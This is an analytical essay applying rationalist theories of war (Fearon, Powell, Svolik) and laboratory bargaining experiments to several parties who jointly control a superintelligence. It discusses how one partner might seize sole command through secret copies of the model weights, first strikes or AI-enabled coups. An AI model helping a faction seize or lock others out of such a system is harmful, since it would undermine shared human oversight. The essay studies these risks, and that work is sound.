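# Conflict and Bargaining Failure Among Parties Who Share Control of a Superintelligence

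## Shared control of one superintelligence and the bargaining model of conflict

Shared control of a superintelligence is an arrangement in which several people, companies or states jointly command one AI system that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The partners, or co-controllers, agree on a decision rule, which sets the votes or consents they need before anyone may use or change the AI. The danger they face from one another is seizure, in which one partner or a faction of several takes sole command, openly or in secret. Whether the AI would obey anyone at all is a separate problem, because the partners would still have to bargain with each other even if it obeyed perfectly.

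Shared control of one AI differs from a world of rival AIs, each controlled by a different party. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (*ARCHES*), a 2020 survey of research problems, calls delegation from several people to one AI "multi/single" and delegation from several people to several AIs "multi/multi". Much of the writing on AI and war concerns rival AIs, typically an American one and a Chinese one. In that situation, a country that dislikes the terms on offer can fall back on its own system. Under shared control there is only one system, so a dissatisfied partner's main alternative is to seize it. Shared control can easily become rivalry, however, because a trained AI consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers that is easy to copy. A partner who copies the weights and has enough compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) can operate the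 AI without the others.

Shared control could take two main forms. A small committee inside a company or government might share control of the AI, such as a board of directors or a mixed group of executives and officials like the one in the scenario *AI 2027*. Alternatively, several states might form a consortium, as in proposals to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the mental work that humans can do) on the model of the satellite organisation Intelsat, or as a joint American and Chinese project. Committee members live under a government, so a director whose colleagues lock her out can go to court, at least while those colleagues have reason to fear a court. Her own power comes from passwords, legal powers and the loyalty of engineers. States in a consortium have no higher authority to police them, but they own territory, data centres and in some cases nuclear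 weapons. *ARCHES* counts an institution as a single party only if it is united and organised enough to behave like one person, and leaves open when that is so. Because each state is made up of many people, a consortium of two governments may also face conflicts over control within each government, like those within a committee.

### Why partners should be able to avoid a fight

The standard tool for thinking about such partners comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began from the fact that fighting is costly. Whatever division a war ends with, both sides would have done better to agree on that division beforehand and save what the fighting cost them. So why do leaders who weigh costs and risks ever go to war? Fearon set aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who make other people pay for their wars. He thought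 both kinds important, but he wanted to know whether war could happen without them. (For shared control, leaving out leaders who shift the costs is a real loss. A chief executive who starts a struggle over an AI may leave most of the damage to shareholders or the public.)

Suppose that two partners share a superintelligence and that sole control of it is worth 100 to each. If they fight over it, each has a one-half chance of winning, and each loses 10 from the fighting itself, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them, while an even split gives each 50. Both partners are at least as well off with any split from 40–60 to 60–40 as they are with fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. Fighting could mean using troops, filing a lawsuit, staging a staff revolt or sabotaging a data centre. The partners could be dividing votes, the AI's working time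 or the income it earns.

In general, let full control be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that partner A wins a fight, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B. A will accept no share below *p* − *a*, and B will accept none below 1 − *p* − *b*. The shares for A that both partners will accept therefore run from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the fight.

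Unequal strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. In an example from Slantchev's (2005) university lecture *Causes of War*, war would give one country a 65 per cent chance of winning a territory worth $10 billion, but would cost it $2 billion and its weaker opponent $1 billion. The stronger country will want at least $4.5 billion and the weaker at least $2.5 billion, which leaves $3 billion to bargain over. Both countries can expect to profit from war, but Fearon's point is that this common explanation of war fails because both could profit more from a deal. Neither side has to make a threat for the terms to reflect what each could take by force.

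The result needs three assumptions: both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ; neither enjoys gambling for its own sake; and they can divide the prize finely. A dislike of gambling widens the range of deals a side will accept. For example, a partner who values a quarter of control half as much as all of it would, at even odds, accept anything above 25 per cent of control rather than fight, even if fighting wasted nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely on the same attitude when they argue that the United States and China could both gain from a deal struck before either knows who will get to superintelligence first. They write that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power afterwards is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

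### What a partner can hide

Bargaining can fail when the partners disagree about who would win a fight. In the earlier example of an even match, if each partner believes its own chance of winning is 60 per cent, each expects 50 out of 100 from a fight, and only an equal split will satisfy both. If each believes its chance is 65 per cent, each expects 55, and no split of 100 can give both that much.

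Fearon accepted this account but thought it was incomplete. Two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same odds, so if they disagree, at least one must have private information about its own strength or resolve. But they could share this information, agree on the odds and find the deal, so Fearon asked why they don't. His answer is that each side wants to avoid a war but also wants good terms, and the wish for good terms gives it a reason to mislead. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal its strength to keep a surprise attack possible or avoid looking like the aggressor.

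A partner may hide how much of the system it could control alone. Suppose firms A and B run a superintelligence together, and officially neither can operate it without the other's key. B may have kept a secret copy of the weights and enough compute to run it. With the copy, B would win a struggle half the time, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. Without the copy, B would win one time in five, so fighting is worth only 20 − 10 = 10. A believes there is a 30 per cent chance that B has a secret copy, and must propose a split that B can accept or reject.

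Offering B 40 is safe and leaves A with 60. Offering B 10 leaves A with 90 if there is no secret copy, but if there is one, B refuses and fights, and A can expect 40. The lower offer is therefore worth an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 to A, so A makes it, knowingly accepting a 30 per cent risk of a struggle. Offering 40 would be better for A only if it thought the chance of a secret copy was above 60 per cent. The calculation follows one of Slantchev's with different numbers, and he stresses that a party in A's position, which trades some risk of disaster for better terms, has made no mistake.

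If B does have the copy, the struggle is worth 40 to each of them, although an even split would have given each 50. Telling A about the copy wouldn't help, because a B without one would make the same claim to get 40 instead of 10, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved a general form of this result. In his model, announcements that require no sacrifice from the speaker don't change the other side's demand or the risk of war. B could prove it has the copy by showing it to A, but then A would know what to look for and could shut it down.

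Japan was in much this position before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. He had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and he knew how much a decade of reform had improved his own army. If Russia's leaders had known this, they might have made the concessions Japan was asking for. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have hurt its chances.

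A party can make its claims believable by taking an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making public promises that a leader would be punished for breaking. But the most convincing signals are those that create a real risk of war. Parties who share control of a superintelligence would face the same problem. One of them could prove that it can command the AI alone by running it for an hour without the others' consent, but the others might well think it was starting to seize control.

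It is less certain how often hidden military strength causes war in practice. If it were a common cause, leaders facing a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in the records of international crises, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suspected that more disagreements about strength might come from the difficulty of working out a complicated problem than from secrets.

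Many wars also end because fighting teaches the two sides what they could not learn from talks. By Slantchev's count, only about 36 per cent of wars since 1815 ended in a clear military victory. In the rest, the two sides settled while both could still have fought on. If one side won a struggle over an AI in an afternoon, the two sides would have no time to learn from the fighting and settle.

### When the prize will not divide

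Fearon took less seriously a second obstacle, that some prizes seem impossible to divide. If one partner must have sole command of the AI, the other gets 0, which is worse than the 40 it could expect from fighting, so no outcome falls inside the bargaining range. Fearon replies that people can nearly always make a prize divisible if they want to. The partner who takes command can give the other something worth between 40 and 60, in money or in concessions on another matter. The partners can also take turns, or toss a coin, which is worth 50 to each of them beforehand and avoids the losses of fighting. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars among their families by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. Fearon thought that when leaders refuse such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics. In 1870, for example, nobody could have proposed that two princes alternate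 on the Spanish throne. Slantchev adds that a leader may call something indivisible as a bargaining tactic, hoping the other side will give way.

Slantchev's remedies for indivisibility include joint ownership. Two countries that cannot split an oil well can set up a company that owns it and divide the profits. Shared control of a superintelligence applies the same remedy, so a world that adopts it has, in principle, already dealt with indivisibility. But these remedies depend on the parties keeping their promises. The loser of a coin toss holds nothing and would do better to fight for an expected 40. A partner who takes sole command of a jointly owned asset can stop paying the others.

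In a commitment problem, a deal that everyone prefers to fighting fails because some party would later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Robert Powell later explained more fully how shifts in power produce the problem.

### What may be different about a superintelligence

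Fearon wrote about states, most of which survive their wars and have to deal with one another again. Partners in a superintelligence might find it harder to avoid conflict, because the winner may never face a rival again, one partner may be able to seize control quickly and with few losses, and strength may be hard to observe. These are assumptions, and the cases that can test them include the histories of dictators and their allies, the quarrels at OpenAI, detailed scenarios, and plans for consortia.

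The claim about a final victory is usually put in terms of decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. States ordinarily keep their promises partly because they will need one another later. A state with such an advantage might no longer need the others, and Patell and Guest conclude that damage to its reputation would probably not restrain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect that once superintelligence exists, the winner will have no incentive to share. But Patell and Guest also think it unclear that anyone could obtain such an advantage, and Fearon himself doubts it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a country able to destroy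 even some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever AI the attacker has. The attacker could remove that danger only with a perfect first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, and a determined opponent could get round a defence by smuggling bombs into the country. This argument is strong for a consortium member with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't apply to a company director, who has no comparable means of retaliation.

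Permanence can also either narrow or widen the bargaining range. Fearon measures the damage from a fight relative to the value of winning it. If permanent control is worth ten times as much as an ordinary victory and the damage stays the same, then damage of 10 on the scale of 100 becomes 1, and the range shrinks from 40–60 to 49–51. But a cautious partner most wants to avoid permanent defeat, and that caution widens the range again. The outcome depends on how ambitious the partners are, which is not a reliable safeguard.

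If seizing control involved little loss, the range would shrink in the same way. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate with them, and Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that advanced AI removes this need because systems loyal to one person can replace those people. If each partner would lose only 1 from the fighting itself, the two can still find a deal, but not if each overrates its chances by two percentage points. When that loss was 10, each had to be wrong by more than ten points to rule out a deal. How fast a seizure could happen is harder to judge. A partner might change the passwords in minutes, but Fearon points out in his 2025 chapter that even a brilliant AI-designed weapon has to pass through factories and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

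Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that strength in AI is hard to observe because AI "escapes easy counting" in a way that planes and missiles do not. They expect parties to judge the balance of power differently, and conclude that two sides might go to war, each believing it has a good chance of winning. They cite Fearon, but part of what they describe is crude measurement, which he would class as a limit on reasoning rather than as private information. Their other example, in which one side enters a confrontation unaware that the other has already broken into its computers, fits his theory better. Kreps, who studies technology and security, adds in her chapter of the 2025 volume that owners can copy, conceal or selectively disclose code in a way they cannot with a missile.

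All these authors have rival states in mind. Partners who run one system together may know more about each other, because they can read the same logs and inspect the same data centre. But they cannot easily establish that no secret system exists elsewhere. Patell and Guest think that ruling one out might require tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. A partner with daily access to the weights is also better placed than any foreign spy to make a secret copy.

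## Two partners and a chance to strike first: the commitment problem, modelled and tested

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that parties who know everything about each other's strength may still fight, because one of them would later gain by breaking any deal they made. On this argument, two partners who opened every log and data centre to each other would remove the danger of hidden strength, but their agreement could still fail.

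Powell took up this problem because private information explains some wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do, so private information can hardly explain why they keep fighting. Britain's path to war with Germany is also hard to explain this way. If uncertainty is the only obstacle to a deal, a country that learns what its opponent wants should always concede it, since conceding is less harmful than fighting. Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939 and became less willing to concede. Powell grants that Hitler misjudged Britain, and doubts that Hitler would have forced a crisis over Poland that spring had he known Britain would fight. But Powell thinks Germany attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 because Britain was standing firm,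 whatever doubts Hitler still had about its resolve.

### When promises cannot keep up with a shift in power

In Powell's model, two parties divide a stream of benefits, such as the income or working time of a jointly owned AI. They cannot commit to future divisions. Either can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits, though force destroys part of them. The share that each could secure by force changes over time.

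A party that expects to grow stronger would like to persuade the other not to attack in the meantime. It can hand over everything the AI produces now and promise a share of what comes later. But the other party won't believe that it will later accept less than it could then take by force. This limits what the first party can credibly offer, and if the other can get more by fighting now, it will fight.

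Let *V* be the total value to be divided, and let *x* and *y* be what A and B could each expect from fighting now. A is about to grow stronger, and *x*′ is what it could expect from fighting in the next period, counted at its value today. The most A can credibly offer B is *V* − *x*′, so B fights if *y* is larger than that. Rearranging and subtracting *x* from both sides gives Powell's condition that bargaining fails if *x*′ − *x* is greater than *V* − *x* − *y*. The left side is the growth in A's power, and the right side is what the two would lose by fighting. Powell found the same condition in models of coups, long civil wars and governments that try to constrain their successors.

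Suppose that control of an AI is worth 1 in total, and a tenth of this comes in the first period. B would win a struggle with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.2 later. In a struggle, each partner loses 0.1 of the remaining value. Fighting now therefore gives B an expected 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If B waits, A can give B all of the first period's value, which is 0.1. After that, 0.9 remains, and B could expect to get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of it by fighting. If A names the terms, it will offer B no more than that, so waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 to B.

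Even if B bargained better than this, it would do worse by waiting than by fighting now. After the first period, A could take 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the remaining 0.9 by force, which is 0.63, and it will not settle for less. That leaves B at most 0.27, or 0.37 with the first period included, which is less than the 0.4 it expects from fighting now. So B fights, and A also expects 0.4, although an equal split that both honoured would have given each 0.5. In Powell's terms, A's power grows by 0.23 (from 0.4 to 0.63), while peace saves only 0.2.

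How large a shift in power the partners can survive without fighting depends heavily on who sets the terms. If A always sets them, B should fight rather than let its chance of winning fall from 50 per cent to below about 43 per cent. If B gets everything that peace saves, it can accept a fall to about 23 per cent.

A large enough payment at the start would also keep the peace. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that this kind of war can happen only if there is some limit on what one side can pay the other at once, and that borrowing could remove the limit. In the example, if A names the later terms, any extra payment to B between 0.21 and 0.41 leaves both partners better off. But few companies or states could raise a fifth of the value of controlling a superintelligence, and a lender would be relying on A to repay once A was even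 stronger. B could also take the money and then fight.

### The partner who runs the system

Such a shift could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose A and B have equal votes over a superintelligence, but A's staff direct it day to day. They decide who has accounts, where the backups are and which new chips to order. At first, B has engineers who know the system and could run it if the partnership broke up. As the AI takes over the engineering, their knowledge goes out of date, while A's staff still give the AI its instructions. A cannot easily promise not to gain strength this way, because it gains it by doing its job.

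B therefore does best to act early, perhaps before A has done anything wrong. A would see this as an unprovoked attack, though B might truthfully say that it wanted only its half of the benefits and had no other way to keep them.

Partners could try to share a prize that can't be divided by taking turns, but this has the same weakness. A partner whose turn in charge is about to end is in B's position, because its chance of winning a struggle is about to drop. Short turns would help if a partner gains strength slowly while in charge, but not if an hour in charge is enough to lock the other out.

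When the partners are governments, power can also shift inside one of them. Powell describes a leader who fights abroad because winning would help him stay in office. Suppose two states share an AI equally, and whichever party governs the first state enjoys 80 per cent of that state's share. The governing party has an even chance of keeping power if it leaves the arrangement alone, and a 95 per cent chance if it seizes the AI and wins. The seizure has even odds and would destroy a fifth of the AI's value. It would leave the first state worse off on average, with 0.4 of the AI's original value instead of 0.5, but would raise the governing party's expected share from 0.25 to about 0.31. To make peace equally attractive to that party, the other state would have to let the first state have about 62 per cent of the AI, and it would rather fight than concede more than 60. Both parties in the first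 state could gain from a peaceful deal if the opposition could commit to sharing its winnings after taking office, but it can't.

### Striking first

A first-strike advantage can ruin a bargain even if nobody is growing stronger. Suppose that whichever partner strikes first wins with probability *p*, and that fighting costs each side 0.1 of the prize. Each partner compares its share with the *p* − 0.1 it could expect from striking first. To keep both of them content the partners would need 2(*p* − 0.1) between them, and they have only 1. So no split keeps the peace if *p* is greater than 0.6. At 0.7, for example, each would want 0.6 of the prize. (Powell's own version makes fighting destroy a fraction of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss. If a fifth is lost, the threshold is 62.5 per cent.)

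Both partners would still be better off without a fight. At *p* = 0.7, the one who strikes first can expect 0.6 and the other 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If each is equally likely to strike first, each can expect 0.4 from a fight, whereas an equal split gives each 0.5. Powell stresses that there are still deals both sides prefer to war, because it is easy to read Fearon as saying that a large first-strike advantage eliminates them. But each side would do better to break such a deal than to keep it.

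He treats the problem as another shift in power. If a partner could strike today with a 70 per cent chance of winning but negotiates instead, the other partner gets the opportunity to strike, and the first partner's chance of winning drops to 30 per cent. B faced the same sort of decline in the earlier example, but here the decision to keep negotiating causes it.

The same rule applies to partners of unequal strength. Peace fails when moving first raises a partner's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose those losses are 20 points, and A wins 90 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 60 per cent when B does. The advantage of striking first is 30 points, so no division is safe. If A would still win 75 per cent of the time after a strike by B, the advantage is only 15 points. The partners could then agree on a share for A of between 80 and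 85 per cent, and neither would gain by attacking.

In this model, a seizure is especially dangerous when each side would lose little in the struggle. If each lost only 0.01, no split would be stable once *p*, the first striker's chance of winning, exceeded 0.51. A stable split is easier to sustain when the partners are averse to risk. If each values a share of control at its square root, so that a quarter of control is worth half as much as full control, an equal split remains stable until *p* passes about 0.71, even if the struggle wastes nothing.

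Partners could try to reduce the advantage of striking first directly. They might delay every command that changes who has access, so that the other side has time to object. Or each could keep a copy of the model weights and enough compute to run it, so that a partner locked out of the main system can retaliate. But separate copies also make it easier to prepare a seizure in secret, which is the problem of hidden strength again.

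### Concessions that strengthen the other side

Partners also bargain over the things they would use in a fight. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where holding the territory gave a military advantage. Even a small concession of this kind would make the next demand harder to resist, so one might expect a country to refuse it.

Fearon found that this fear is not enough to cause a war. In his 1996 model, a state's strength rises smoothly with the territory it holds. The state that is gaining makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other state equally well off conceding or fighting. The other state concedes every time, so there is no war, but it may end up with much less than it began with.

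The result changes if strength jumps, as it might when a state gains a mountain pass. The side that has been giving way may then fight rather than give up the pass. In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can cause a war if both sides are patient, partly because the damage from war becomes trivial compared with an endless stream of benefits. Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, and found that a small jump is still enough if the side making demands also sets the terms. If the side making concessions sets them, it has more to lose from war, so the jump must be bigger. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

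For partners in a superintelligence, extra working time on the AI or a few more chips would probably shift the balance of power gradually. A copy of the weights, like the mountain pass, would shift it suddenly, at least for a partner that already has the compute to run it. A single committee vote could have a similar effect if it turned an even split into a majority. Partners may therefore trade compute and income for years and then fight over a single request for access.

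Powell applied the same reasoning to prizes that cannot be divided. A coin toss, or another lottery that destroys nothing, would leave both sides better off than a fight, so a deal always exists. The difficulty is holding the loser to it. Powell compares such a lottery to arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will prefer an arbitrator to a court if each firm's chances of winning are about the same with either, but only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. He concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

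In a laboratory experiment, Sheremeta found that participants often avoided conflict by accepting the result of a draw, although no binding contract required them to. They did so most reliably in groups that had chosen to pay for the draw. Yet charging for the draw led to more conflict overall than providing it free or imposing it. Willingness to pay may have mainly identified people who already meant to keep their word. If so, a charge would help partners recognise one another's intentions but do little to change them.

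### The cost of keeping watch

The model so far includes losses from fighting but assumes that staying ready to fight takes no resources. If it does take resources, peace can fail even if power never shifts. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a large nuclear force. He apparently thought the United States could deter it, but he worried that the expense of doing so indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment.

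Powell turned this worry into a model. Suppose a jointly owned AI produces output worth 1 a year, and each partner receives half but spends 0.12 on guarding against the other, leaving each with 0.38. A decisive fight would permanently destroy a fifth of the output, but the winner could stop guarding and keep the remaining 0.8. At even odds, the fight is worth 0.4 a year to each partner, so both prefer it. If the partners are patient and attacking gives no advantage, at least one will want to fight whenever a fight destroys less than the two together spend on guarding, and any advantage to the attacker makes peace harder to maintain.

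McBride and Skaperdas found that two identical rivals can end up fighting for this reason. In their model, a fight does damage only in the year it happens, and the winner never faces a challenge again. Suppose each partner spends 0.1 a year on guarding, and a fight would waste half of one year's output. On average, each partner would lose 0.25 in the year of the fight and gain 0.1 in every later year. Fighting is therefore worthwhile if they expect more than two and a half further years.

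This reverses the usual argument that people who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to behave well. If the loser can never hit back, a longer future mainly increases the value of winning early and the total resources used for guarding.

Guarding a superintelligence might mean paying for inspectors and engineers who duplicate each other's work, and for compute that each side keeps idle in case it needs to respond. Waiting for two approvals before every change would add to the cost, but the total could still be small compared with what the AI earns. The history since 1953 is also mildly encouraging, since the United States kept paying to deter the Soviet Union, rather than attacking it, until it broke up in 1991. But a nuclear war would soon have cost far more than any amount of guarding, and partners who could seize an AI with little loss would have less reason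 to be patient.

### What people do in the laboratory

Historians cannot rerun a crisis with one condition changed, so several researchers have turned these models into games played for money. In Quek (2015), *Rationalist Experiments on War*, pairs of players act as leaders of two countries dividing a prize of 10 points. If they fight, the prize is split according to their strength and each player loses 2 points. In the first stage they are equally strong, so a war leaves each with 3 points (5 − 2). In the second stage A is stronger, so a war leaves A with 5 (7 − 2) and B with 1 (3 − 2). A proposes a division in the first stage, and B can either fight or go on to the second. In some rounds the computer holds A to that proposal, and in others A may change it after becoming stronger. When A can change it, A could leave B with only 1 point, because B would get no more by fighting at that stage.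 If B expects this, B should fight in the first stage and get 3.

Players spent five rounds either with or without enforcement, then switched to the other condition. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* reports the share of games that ended in war before and after the switch. Among players who knew each other's costs, it rose from 33 to 67 per cent in groups that lost enforcement and fell from 56 to 11 per cent in groups that gained it. Among players who did not know each other's costs, it rose from 11 to 67 per cent when enforcement stopped and fell from 71 to 43 per cent when it began.

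These figures probably rest on very few games, since they match counts out of nine or seven. Five later rounds provide 151 decisions by players in B's position, who could now start a war at any moment. The regression results for those rounds imply that B chose war about 73 per cent of the time without enforcement and 8 per cent with it. Hiding the costs of war made no significant difference to the rate of conflict. That supports Powell's view that openness would not keep a bargain from failing when the partners' relative power is changing. Power shifted in every version of the game, so the experiment did not test whether secrets cause conflict when power is steady.

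Some bargains failed even though the computer enforced them. In the first three rounds, most of these failures came after A had offered B exactly what B would get from a war. B lost nothing by refusing, and often refused. A stronger partner who offers the other only the smallest acceptable share may therefore run a risk of refusal that the simplest models leave out.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether a longer future makes this kind of conflict more likely. He had 72 students play a bargaining game. After each period, the computer continued the game with a probability of 30 per cent for half the students (the short game) and 70 per cent for the other half (the long game). Player A offered player B a share of that period's prize. If B refused, they fought. Each lost a fifth of one period's prize, and a lottery gave the winner the whole prize for as long as the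 game lasted. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 30 per cent chance after that. The model predicts that A's first offer in the short game will be 73 per cent and B will accept it, but that no first offer in the long game is large enough for B to accept.

Each student played every other student in the session once, then repeated the series. In the first series, B refused the opening offer about equally often in both groups, 55 per cent in the short game and 54 per cent in the long one. In the second, the rates were 51 and 63 per cent, a difference that could still be chance (*p* = 0.08). The gap was much clearer when A had offered at least 70 per cent of the prize, with B refusing 35 per cent of those offers in the short game and 61 per cent in the long one.

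So experience moved the players only part of the way towards the prediction. Half of the bargains in the short game failed when the model predicted that none would, and A's offers there averaged 63 per cent, well short of 73. Tingley also ran the long game with students in a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were nine percentage points more likely than the others to refuse an opening offer, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. People who understand the problem better may be more inclined to strike early, so expert advisers could make conflict between partners more likely.

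McBride and Skaperdas tested the version in which neither side is in decline. Their participants chose between settling for a certain payment and gambling on a conflict that would eliminate the loser. They chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue, especially compared with a single-round game. The result agrees with Tingley's, although the reason for fighting is different, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one design.

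Other experiments suggest conditions that make peace easier. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a rising player and a declining one shared a prize over 21 periods, while the rising player's strength went from 20 to 80 per cent of the total. In theory, it should make no difference whether the prize grows or shrinks, but conflict was most common with a shrinking prize and least common with a growing one. Only with a growing prize did players fight significantly less than the theory predicts. A superintelligence would probably be a growing prize, which is somewhat reassuring. But a challenge in this game changes only how the players divide the current period's prize, and both players remain in the game for the next period. If the winner could keep all the later growth, that growth would also be a reason to fight.

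Abbink (2019) let players buy weapons, and the better-armed player could pay for a strike that wiped out nearly all of the victim's future earnings and its ability to strike back. This is closer to a seizure. A balance of power kept the peace effectively, and trade that benefited both players made attacks less likely, though it did not necessarily prevent an arms race. Deterrence also worked better when players could not see each other's weapons, so more openness may not always be safer. A player who has to guess whether it is ahead may hold back because it does not know that it can strike.

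### From a few dollars to a superintelligence

Each point in Quek's game was worth 50 cents, and Tingley's students took home about $20 on average. Quek argues that small stakes may understate the problem, because people who distrust a stranger over a few dollars should be more distrustful when betrayal could get people killed. That is plausible, but higher stakes could also make people more afraid of the fight itself. Experimenters set the cost of war in advance as a fraction of the prize, so the results help to show how people behave when the losses from a seizure are small or large, but not how large the losses from a real seizure would be.

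The players also knew their exact chances of winning and faced a new, anonymous opponent after each game. Partners in an AI project would have to guess their chances, and they would know one another and have lawyers, colleagues and reputations to consider. The most useful findings are probably the comparisons, such as the large effect of enforcement in Quek's game. The rates of 73 and 63 per cent are poor guides to how often real partners would fight.

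Quek looked for the same reasoning outside the laboratory, in records of the 1941 meetings where Japan's leaders decided on war. In July they accepted that war with the United States was possible but had no specific plan to attack it. The American oil embargo began on 1 August. By September the head of the planning board was warning that Japan's liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, and officials predicted in the conference papers that any concession would lead the United States to demand more. The leaders set an October deadline for war preparations, and in December they attacked.

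The case shows that leaders sometimes think this way, but not how often, because Quek chose it for its sudden shift in power and unusually complete records. Japan's leaders set their deadline while they still had fuel because they expected to be weaker once it was gone. A partner who gradually cut off another's compute to discipline it would give that partner a similar reason to act before the supply ran out.

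## Dictators and their allies: how shared rule without an outside enforcer has ended

Most dictators depend on generals, party bosses or regional chiefs, who support them in exchange for a share of power, and no court can enforce the deal. Parties who share control of a superintelligence could be in the same position. Dictatorships therefore provide many real cases of people who had to maintain such a bargain themselves, with higher stakes than any experiment could offer, since the losers often went to prison or died.

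### Losing power a little at a time

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. He might, for example, put his own man in charge of an ally's police force, or settle a question before the others meet. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, but they see his moves imperfectly and can't always tell a power grab from ordinary business. If they rebelled at every suspicious sign, they would wreck a government that benefits them all, so they let some power grabs pass. Each one they let pass makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

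Suppose the allies' share of power is worth 50 to them and the dictator takes 5. A successful rebellion would restore the 50, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If they think he will stop there, they can keep 45 by not rebelling, so rebellion is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent (0.9 × 50 = 45). If they expect him to go on until they have only 20 left, a chance above 40 per cent is enough. A dictator who takes power in small steps therefore benefits when his allies are unsure how far he will go.

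Dictators often dismiss rivals in full view of the other insiders, so secrecy can't fully explain why their allies fail to stop them. Allies who know exactly what a dictator is doing still have to guess how many others would join a rebellion. And if several of them are strong enough to resist him, each would rather someone else took the risk.

Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, show how this guess weakens the deterrent. In their model, a government needs a certain share of the country's power to survive, and the ruler recruits just enough allies to reach it. Suppose the share is 60 per cent. A ruler who holds 10 per cent needs allies with another 50. People outside the government hold the remaining 40, so a challenger who wins them all over still needs 20 from the ruler's allies, which is 40 per cent of the allies' power. A ruler who holds 30 per cent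 needs allies with only 30, so the challenger must win over two-thirds of the allies' power. Once the ruler holds 40 per cent, the challenger needs every ally.

Each ally privately forms a slightly different estimate of what the challenger would give her. An ally who is exactly undecided has no idea how many others will join, and treats every proportion as equally likely. If the rebellion needs two-thirds of the allies, she therefore puts its chance of failure at two-thirds. She joins only if the challenger's offer is worth more than

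(chance of failure) × (what the ruler pays her + the penalty for a failed rebellion).

If the ruler pays her 1 and the penalty is also 1, she needs an offer above 0.8 when the ruler holds 10 per cent of the power, and above 1.33 when he holds 30 per cent. The formula also implies that a ruler can deter rebellion by raising either the pay or the penalty, and will choose whichever costs him less.

Svolik calls a dictatorship a *contested autocracy* while the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader. It becomes an *established autocracy* once he has gained so much power that they can't. His main example of this change is Stalin, whose rise he traces in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Stalin began as a fairly obscure revolutionary. In 1922 he became general secretary of the Communist Party, which let him fill posts across the country. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev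 against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by 1929 had defeated Bukharin as well. He had all four killed by 1940. Boix and Svolik date the end of this process to the purges of 1936–38, after which his allies could no longer have removed him.

The final shift from shared rule to one-man rule can also be sudden. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find that dictators quickly gain much more personal power after a failed coup, because the attempt gives them a strong motive and an opportunity to act against the ruling coalition. Allies who attempt a coup and fail may therefore bring about the one-man rule they were trying to prevent.

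### What the records of dictators show

Svolik's data cover the leaders of dictatorships from 1946 to 2008. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports that about two-thirds of the changes of leader broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. Of 303 leaders who lost power unconstitutionally, Svolik found that insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed about one in ten. Half of all leaders lasted no more than about three and a half years.

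These figures record how leaders lost power, which is different from how power-sharing bargains ended. A coup by insiders may end shared rule, but it may also be the allies carrying out the threat that was meant to protect it. If allies remove a dictator who tried to take all the power, that counts as a success for the deterrent, at least if they then share power again. The 68 per cent is therefore not a failure rate for power sharing, but it does show that the main danger to these leaders came from the people they ruled with.

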